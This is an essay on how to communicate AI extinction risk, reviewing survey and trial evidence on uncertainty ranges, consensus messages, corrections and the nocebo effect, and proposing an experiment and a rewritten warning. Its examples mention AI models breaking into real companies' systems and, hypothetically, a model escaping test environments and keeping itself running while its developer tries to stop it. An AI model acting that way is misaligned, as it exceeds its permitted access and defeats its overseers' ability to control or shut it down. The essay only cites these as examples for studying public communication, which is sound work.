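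Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, on the assumption that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from the range of 40 to 60 per cent to the range of 60 to 80, which sounds more dramatic, but 61 per cent of people did not change their answer at all. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate:

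| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

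The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and confidence rose most among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, and people have good reason to change their minds when they first meet an argument. But their confidence is not evidence that their estimates are accurate. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent, so they disagree widely, and one evening gives people little basis for certainty in either direction.

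Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relation to their estimates. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with it gave higher estimates. If familiarity improves judgment, some of those estimates were too high. But familiarity may mainly make people stubborn, in which case the newcomers may have been the only ones who listened. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and the change among self-described experts came from just two people.

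### Stories about one's own life

Extinction is hard to picture, but a personal story might make a distant risk feel closer. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested this with an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. After a person answers questions about their circumstances, the system writes an opening, then suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses. The stories were about cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not risks from AI.

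The first experiment had 1,007 participants and the second 894. Some participants used the system to write a story about the risk, some read an expert's story about the same subject, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In both experiments, writing about the risk made it feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites.

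The effect on policy views was less consistent. Writing raised support for science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of unrelated writing. For satellite security the effect was 0.54, which puts the average writer above about 71 per cent of the people who read the expert's story. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. AI has also had heavy coverage, so a similar story about AI might make the risk feel close without changing many views on policy.

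Detail made the stories vivid but also gave people something to reject. Some participants said the 14-month wait for a specialist was the most effective part of the funding story, while others could not believe it. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy.

Feeling close to a satellite attack doesn't help a person judge how likely one is. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to make real or invented risks feel personal "regardless of accuracy". Benn Jordan's film about data centres did something similar with ordinary interviews, since a viewer who lives near a data centre could easily imagine getting headaches too.

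### Telling people what scientists agree on

Another approach is to report how many experts agree instead of telling a story. According to the gateway belief model, from research on climate communication, people who learn that scientists agree about something first revise their estimate of that agreement, and then their own beliefs and feelings change. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. These were in turn associated with more support for AI research.

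These messages promoted AI research, so the experiments did not test warnings. They do suggest that people rely on expert agreement when judging AI, at least when the message is positive. Appealing to expert agreement would be harder for existential risk because experts agree much less about it. A message implying that experts expect extinction would be false. An accurate message could say that many experts take the possibility seriously and that their estimates differ enormously, but it is unclear whether this would influence people in the same way.

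A message about scientific consensus may also change what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) examined this for climate change in an experiment with a nationally representative US sample of 2,545 people. A study of AI warnings could likewise measure how each message affects people's opinion of those who issued it.

### More concerned or better informed?

A message can make people more worried without making their worry more accurate. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and the negative ones raised it. Since both kinds changed people's views, a message's effectiveness alone cannot show that it brought people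 nearer to the truth. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

In an informal poll for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. One of the arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, and people rated it the third most compelling of eleven.

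The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of the chance of extinction. It included expert estimates of, for example, 5 per cent, while the average participant had started at 24. A commenter suggested that people moved towards the experts' figure. If so, the least persuasive message did teach people something. The poll was small and was not carefully analysed, but it shows why "compelling" is a poor measure of a good warning.

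Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so researchers cannot mark people's estimates right or wrong. They can measure whether people tell strong evidence from weak:

discernment = average belief in well-supported claims − average belief in weak claims

Suppose people rate well-supported claims about AI at 6 out of 10 and weak ones at 4. After watching a frightening video, they rate them at 7 and 6. They are more concerned overall, including about the real dangers, but their discernment, measured as the difference between the two ratings, has halved from 2 to 1.

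None of the experiments on warnings described here measured this. Hoes and Gilardi came closest by asking about conspiracies and unrelated falsehoods, which could show whether alarming headlines make people more credulous in general. Research on credibility is a little further along. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) found that 862 Germans trusted a medical chatbot more after an article stressing progress than after one stressing risk, but it measured trust in the AI, not in whoever gave the warning.

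Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that did vary the source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. They rated the post's credibility, and rated their trust in science before and after reading it. The experiment could show which sources people believe, but not how a discredited warning affects them, because each person read only one post and nobody refuted it.

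### The missing experiment

Research outside AI suggests that failures can lower trust in a whole field. To test this for AI, an experiment would have to show people a weak claim of harm, then its refutation, and then a well-founded warning. The infrasound claim about data centres would serve as the weak claim, and the documented break-ins by AI models as the warning. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups.

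| Group | Reads first | Reads next | Reads last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted claim | Data centre infrasound makes neighbours ill | Blind trials that found no such illness | Models broke into real companies' systems |
| Unrefuted claim | Data centre infrasound makes neighbours ill | An unrelated article | Models broke into real companies' systems |
| No claim | An unrelated article | An unrelated article | Models broke into real companies' systems |

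The damage done by the whole episode is then:

loss of belief = average belief in the warning with no claim − average belief in it after the refuted claim

The group that never sees the refutation is necessary because a frightening claim on its own could make people more likely to believe the next one. Comparing this group with the others would separate that effect from the effect of the refutation.

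Half of each group should read that the warning comes from the organisation that made the infrasound claim, and half that it comes from an unconnected one. Some loss of trust in the first organisation would be reasonable, but an equal loss in the unconnected one would mean that people were blaming it for someone else's mistake. A second version could replace infrasound with an exaggerated claim about AI, such as StopAI's reported claim about sudden extinction. Trust should arguably fall further here, because the claim and the later warning have more in common.

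At the end, all participants should rate both the warning about break-ins and a new weak claim. If those who had seen the refutation doubted the new claim but still believed the warning, they would have learned something useful from the episode. If they doubted both equally, they would have become cynical.

The experiment would need to be large, because effects of this kind tend to be small. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about:

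n = 16 / d²

A difference of 0.1 requires 1,600 people per group. Three sequences and two sources make six groups, or 9,600 people in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Researchers should question some of them again after a month, since people may forget the refutation and remember the scare. They should exclude anyone who lives beside a data centre, because the infrasound article could give such people symptoms. At the end, they should tell all participants which claims were weak.

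## Trials of ways to communicate uncertain risks

Researchers have tested several ways of presenting uncertain risks, mostly with official statistics and vaccines, and communicators can use the results without waiting for an experiment on AI warnings. Most of these trials measured trust, worry or willingness to act. Calibrated trust depends more on discernment, the ability to tell strong claims from weak ones. Few trials measured discernment directly, but several provide some indirect evidence about it.

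### Numbers and words

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. To test this, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, for instance that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". In the results, higher scores mean more perceived uncertainty or more trust:

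| Version | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the verbal statement that the figure was uncertain significantly lowered trust. Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, it lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21, while the range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. The comparison favours the range a little, because the range went only 5 per cent either side of the figure. Readers told only that a figure is uncertain may imagine a much larger error, which is a good reason to give the range.

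Weaker wording, such as "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make readers think the figure was any more uncertain than when it appeared alone.

The results are less encouraging about whether readers trust a figure with a narrow range more than one with a wide range, as they should. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and readers hardly noticed. Even the doubled range went only about 10 per cent either side, so people may have reasonably thought all three figures precise. But in the third experiment, the text gave a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. This very wide range did not significantly lower trust in the figure, but writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" did. Readers evidently responded to the format more than to the amount of uncertainty.

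In October 2019, 1,531 readers took part in a trial on the BBC News website, answering questions about an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent. One version added that the true figure was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. Readers who saw this range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than other readers did, but were just as trusting of it and of the statisticians. However, the range included the earlier figure of 3.8 per cent, so unemployment might not have risen at all, and the survey had no question about whether readers realised this.

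AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically to the public. This fairly reflects the experiments, but they concerned facts about the past and present, whereas most warnings about AI concern the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) partly filled this gap with Covid-19 figures. In its main experiment, with 10,519 people in several countries, presenting a figure with a range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. A further experiment found similar results for estimates of future figures.

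Covid statisticians could calculate their ranges from data, which nobody can do for human extinction. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, suggests that people respond well to ranges partly because a range implies that the speaker has some control over the uncertainty. If so, someone who gives a range for the risk of an AI catastrophe may gain unearned trust unless they explain that the range is a judgement. The paper also reports that people react worst to uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts. Much of the uncertainty in the debate about AI and extinction comes from such disagreement.

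### When events turn out differently

Stating a range may also protect trust if the estimate later gets worse. In December 2020 Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 British adults how safe or effective a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine was, giving some of them a range around the estimate. The range did not significantly reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to be vaccinated. Everyone then received an update that was worse than the original estimate but just inside the range. Confidence in the vaccine fell less among people who had seen the range.

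Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found that communicating uncertainty had a similar benefit for trust in the speaker. They showed 328 British adults a government announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then new research that found the vaccine less effective. Trust in the government fell 0.34 standard deviations further after the certain announcement than after the uncertain one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). A listener who followed Bayes' rule would respond in broadly the same way.

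Both trials tested reassurances that proved too optimistic. People may judge a false alarm, the opposite error, differently because nothing bad has happened to them. The closest evidence that Batteux and colleagues cite also concerns a harm that occurred. People who learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the earlier forecasts thought forecasters who had given ranges were more credible and less to blame than those who had given a single figure. In a similar study of geological forecasts, ranges made no clear difference.

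A communicator could also abuse this protection by giving a very wide range. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at between 1 and 99 per cent can never be shown to be wrong, but tells the listener almost nothing. The range helps people judge the source only if it is narrow enough for events to count as evidence against it.

### Uncertainty that the evidence does not justify

A message can express more uncertainty without being more honest. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public information on vaccines and autism from stating that there was no link to stressing that a link could not be ruled out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans in three groups. One group saw the earlier version, one saw the new version, and the third served as a comparison.

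According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to accept conspiracy theories and the selective use of research. Their beliefs about vaccines moved away from the evidence. Their loss of trust in the CDC is harder to judge, because an agency that misrepresents the research on its own subject deserves less trust.

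"Cannot be ruled out" is uninformative because it is true of nearly everything, including illness from inaudible infrasound. A statement that nobody can rule out extinction from next year's AI models covers a chance of one in a billion as well as one in three. An AI company's statement that nobody has proved its model dangerous has the same problem. The researchers recommend setting any uncertainty against the whole body of evidence, which would require both the person warning of extinction and the company to describe what people have tested and what they found.

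### Balanced evidence

Health agencies and campaigners usually write to persuade. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with versions that followed five rules. Under these rules, writers should aim to inform, present both benefits and risks without giving weak evidence equal weight, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

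The first experiment compared a message from Britain's National Health Service, which described Covid-19 vaccines simply as safe and effective, with a balanced version that added trial results, the frequency of side effects, and a statement that nobody yet knew how long immunity would last. Among 1,959 unvaccinated adults, trust in the two versions was about the same. In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power station, and the balanced version earned slightly more trust than the persuasive one. On a seven-point scale, trust in the information averaged 4.92 for the balanced version and 4.70 for the persuasive version, and trust in its producer averaged 4.63 and 4.35.

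In both experiments the gain came mainly from people who began with a neutral or negative view of the technology. The most enthusiastic supporters of vaccination, about 14 per cent of the sample, trusted the persuasive message slightly more. A campaigner who tests messages only on supporters could therefore choose the version that sceptics trust least.

People who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported the new plant more than those who read the balanced one, although they trusted the message less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive message had raised it, the balanced message had lowered it, or both. The vaccine messages produced no such difference in people's intentions.

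These experiments changed many things at once, so they cannot show which of the five rules mattered. All the persuasive messages promoted a technology, so the results might differ for a balanced warning against a technology. Readers recognised the balanced nuclear message as more balanced and more open about its evidence, but nobody tested whether it made them better at judging other claims about nuclear power.

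Labelling the quality of evidence comes closer to helping people tell strong claims from weak ones. In earlier experiments that Kerr and colleagues review, people trusted a claim less when a label said it rested on low-quality research than when the label said high-quality or there was no label. Leaving out the label therefore most benefits those with the weakest evidence. Labels for AI warnings would work much better if journalists or reviewers applied them to everyone's claims, since an honest organisation that labels only its own will look worse than a careless rival that uses no labels.

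### Openness about drawbacks

Trust and support moved in opposite directions in the nuclear experiment and in larger experiments on vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested vague and open descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, an open message might describe the vaccine as less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" with "acceptable" side effects.

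Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, and it did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

People should be less willing to take a worse vaccine, even if a health agency might see the fall in acceptance as a failure. They could take its faults into account only when told about them. Of the practices in these trials, openness about drawbacks has some of the best evidence that people use the information sensibly. In a real epidemic, though, even a justified fall in vaccination can lead to deaths, and the trust gained now might not make up for them later.

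An AI developer faces a similar choice when it publishes safety tests. It can write that a model has robust safeguards, or that testers got past the safeguards in a given number of attempts. The vaccine experiments suggest that the second statement would put some customers off but earn the developer more trust. The gain in trust is less certain for a company than for a health authority, because some readers may take the admission as marketing.

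### Precautionary advice

Authorities sometimes recommend precautions before anyone knows whether a danger is real. In 2000 a British expert group found no good evidence that mobile phones damaged health but still advised discouraging children from making unnecessary calls. Such advice might reassure people that somebody is looking after them, or make them suspect there is something to fear.

Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz (2005) told some participants in a study about precautions against the electromagnetic fields from mobile phone technology. This made them see the fields as more dangerous and did not increase their trust in how the authorities protected public health. Wiedemann and a larger team (2013) later ran similar experiments in nine countries and found weaker and less consistent effects. Neither project gives any reason to expect precautionary advice to calm people, though it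 may not always alarm them.

People can reasonably become more worried when officials advise against something. Officials seldom advise against harmless things, so the advice is some evidence that they know of a danger. The advice misleads people only if it is a precaution against an unknown risk and they assume the risk is known. Many people made this mistake when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

The obvious remedy is to give the reason for a precaution when announcing it. A company delaying a model could say whether the model had failed a safety test or testing was unfinished. However, the mobile phone experiments do not establish that people would remember the difference. A trial could tell two groups about the same delay, give each a different reason, and ask how dangerous the model was. If both groups gave the same answer, the explanation would have failed to convey the difference.

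### Explaining the nocebo effect

People who already feel ill need a different kind of message. *Health complaints and wind turbines* (Crichton and Petrie, 2015) tested whether learning about the nocebo effect could relieve symptoms that people blamed on infrasound. The 66 volunteers in Auckland, aged 17 to 70, first watched a film about the supposed dangers of turbine infrasound, then listened to audible wind farm noise with weak infrasound for 14 minutes. As in the earlier Auckland experiments, their symptoms increased and their mood worsened.

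Before a second session, the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to watch one of two more films. One explained that infrasound is common and harmless at the levels turbines produce, and described the nocebo effect. The other presented biological theories, including Pierpont's idea that infrasound disturbs the sense of balance. During the second session, symptoms and mood returned to their starting levels in the group that saw the nocebo film. In the other group, symptoms stayed high and concern about wind farms increased further.

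This result is encouraging and unusually practical, but the participants were healthy volunteers who had become afraid only minutes earlier, so it may not hold for people who have blamed a turbine for years. No group received plain reassurance without the nocebo explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the explanation itself was what worked. Crichton and Petrie also cite a study of people who believed mobile phones made them ill. Learning that they could not tell a real signal from a sham one did not reduce their later symptoms. The nocebo explanation might work better, but only a trial with long-term sufferers could establish that.

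The volunteers' ratings of the films are the best evidence on whether they could tell a well-supported explanation from a weak one, and the results are discouraging. The group shown the nocebo explanation rated it 82 out of 100 for how convincing it was and 76 for whether it was correct. The group shown the biological theories rated them 83 and 78. People believed whichever explanation they had seen, although one had much better evidence than the other. The nocebo film therefore corrected a mistaken belief but did not make viewers better at recognizing other mistaken claims.

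A similar film could also reassure people about something that really was making them ill. Anyone who uses one near a data centre should first measure the noise and air pollution, and should still give residents a fair hearing. Wording matters too, because patients can feel insulted by a psychological explanation. Crichton and Petrie presented the nocebo effect as a normal human reaction and avoided suggesting that the symptoms were imaginary.

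### Corrections and advance warnings

Most trials of corrections measure whether people stop believing something false, but it is just as important to know whether they also stop believing true things. In autumn 2022, researchers tested for both effects with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on their group, participants saw fact-checks, tips on judging the news, or news reports about misinformation, while a control group saw other posts. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false statements on a four-point scale.

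The American results show why both kinds of statement matter. The changes are in scale points relative to the control group, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who had made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| News about misinformation, with context on how rare it is | −0.27 | −0.13 | +0.14 |
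| News about misinformation, without that context | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

Only the fact-checks made people significantly better at telling true statements from false ones. News about misinformation without context made people doubt both almost equally, and in Poland it made them worse at telling the two apart. In Hong Kong nothing had a significant effect. In the American follow-up a week later, all the effects had gone, so a single correction probably does little lasting good or harm.

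Even a fact-check that improves discernment can do more harm than good if people seldom meet false claims. Suppose that doubting a true statement is as bad as believing a false one to the same degree. The American fact-check then does more good than harm only if the share of false claims people meet is above:

0.106 / (0.106 + 0.352) ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent

False claims are a much smaller share of most people's news than that. The calculation also assumes that the extra doubt spreads to everything people read, which the experiment did not test. Still, it suggests aiming corrections at people who have probably heard the false claim, such as residents near a data centre who have seen a video about infrasound, rather than at the whole country.

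Psychologists call one version of this problem the tainted truth effect. People who are warned, after reading an accurate account, that it contained errors come to reject true details from it. Freeze and colleagues (2021) found that wrongly labelling an accurate political news report as misleading lowered its credibility and impaired people's memory of it. Valid warnings only slightly helped readers reject false details. A critic who wrongly calls a sound AI warning a hoax could do similar damage, as could a safety group that wrongly dismisses reassuring test results.

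Advance warnings, or prebunks, describe a misleading claim or a common persuasion trick before people encounter it. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) compared them with later corrections in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, using misinformation about climate change and Covid-19. Both made people less vulnerable to the misinformation, and the corrections worked slightly better. Naming the European Commission as the source made little difference overall, but corrections that named it did less to discredit false claims among people who distrusted the European Union.

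Prebunks may work partly by making people more suspicious in general. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of online games that teach players how misinformation works. They separated the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to give one answer, as the Finnish researchers did when they tested whether people could detect infrasound. The games had made players more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true news from false.

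The safest approach is probably to name one claim and explain what is wrong with it. For data centre infrasound, a correction would describe the blind trials and add that there is good evidence for complaints about audible noise and air pollution. A general warning that the internet is full of scare stories about technology would be more likely to make people doubt those complaints too, and perhaps warnings about AI itself.

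### Admitting mistakes and disclosing interests

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations that work on existential risk, notes that past errors and funding can make people doubt an otherwise sound message. Communicators cannot change their past errors or funding, but they can choose whether to mention them.

Admitting an error usually reduces trust in the source. Freitag and colleagues (2023) found that correcting news organisations' mistakes made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the organisation. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Keeping quiet is better for the source only if nobody else finds out. In an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues (2016), readers thought a science blogger more honest and better-intentioned if he pointed out a flaw in his own study than if another scientist did.

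Disclosing a financial interest can make people too distrustful of good research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors rightly trusted well-designed trials more than poor ones. But they trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, and they marked down rigorous trials as heavily as weak ones. Some discount is sensible, since a company can hide unfavourable results, but it should be smaller for a well-designed trial.

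Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off.

These experiments suggest that an AI company should do more than admit that it profits from its models. It could also say which of its findings outsiders have checked, to give readers a reason to trust some claims more than others. The experiments do not justify hiding that financial interest, which others may discover anyway.

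### Rewriting an AI warning

StopAI's reported claim that any AI model above a certain size risked causing sudden extinction is a good one to rewrite. A group that had made this claim, but still thought extinction a serious risk, might write instead:

> AI systems much more capable than today's could kill everyone, or leave people permanently unable to control their own future. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of this within 100 years at 5 per cent or less. Our own estimate is 10 to 30 per cent. Both figures are judgements, because there are no past cases to calculate from. Today's models have broken into real companies' computer systems, but no test has shown that they could cause extinction. We used to say, wrongly, that any model above a certain size was a threat. We are a campaign group, and our donors share our concern. We will lower our estimate if, by the end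 of 2028, outside testers can no longer get leading models to break out of test environments. We will raise it if a model escapes and keeps itself running for a week while its developer tries to stop it.

The 10 to 30 per cent range is invented to show the form, and a real group would have to explain how it reached its own figure. The survey result is real. The warning uses the median because it shows more fairly than the average how far the group departs from expert opinion.

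Trials support some parts of the new version, while others rest on judgement:

| Part of the warning | Why include it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Readers can tell what would count as the warning coming true | Judgement |
| A probability range | Ranges cost less trust than vague statements of uncertainty | Trials, mostly of measured quantities |
| A time span | Without one, events can hardly ever count against the claim | Judgement, supported by probability theory |
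| The grade of evidence | People trust a claim less when a label says its evidence is poor | Trials of research-quality labels |
| The earlier mistake | Corrections make beliefs more accurate, though they cost trust | Trials of news reports and a science blog |
| The group's interest | Readers can allow for bias, though they do it crudely | Trials of medical research and financial advice |
| What would change the estimate | Readers can check later whether the group keeps its word | Judgement |

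Nobody has tested the parts together in a warning about AI. The new version is also much longer than the original, as Kerr and colleagues' balanced vaccine message was (542 words against 289), so fewer people will finish it or pass it on. A headline will probably have to leave most of it out. If there is room for only one sentence, it should keep the harm, the probability and the time span: "We think there is a 10 to 30 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control within 100 years, but most AI researchers think it less likely."

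The rewritten warning will probably frighten people less than the original, and it may win the group fewer supporters. To test whether it is better, researchers could show each version to a different group of people and ask both groups to judge a documented break-in by an AI model and a baseless rumour about one. The new version would be better if its readers more clearly believed the break-in and doubted the rumour, even if they were no more worried about AI.
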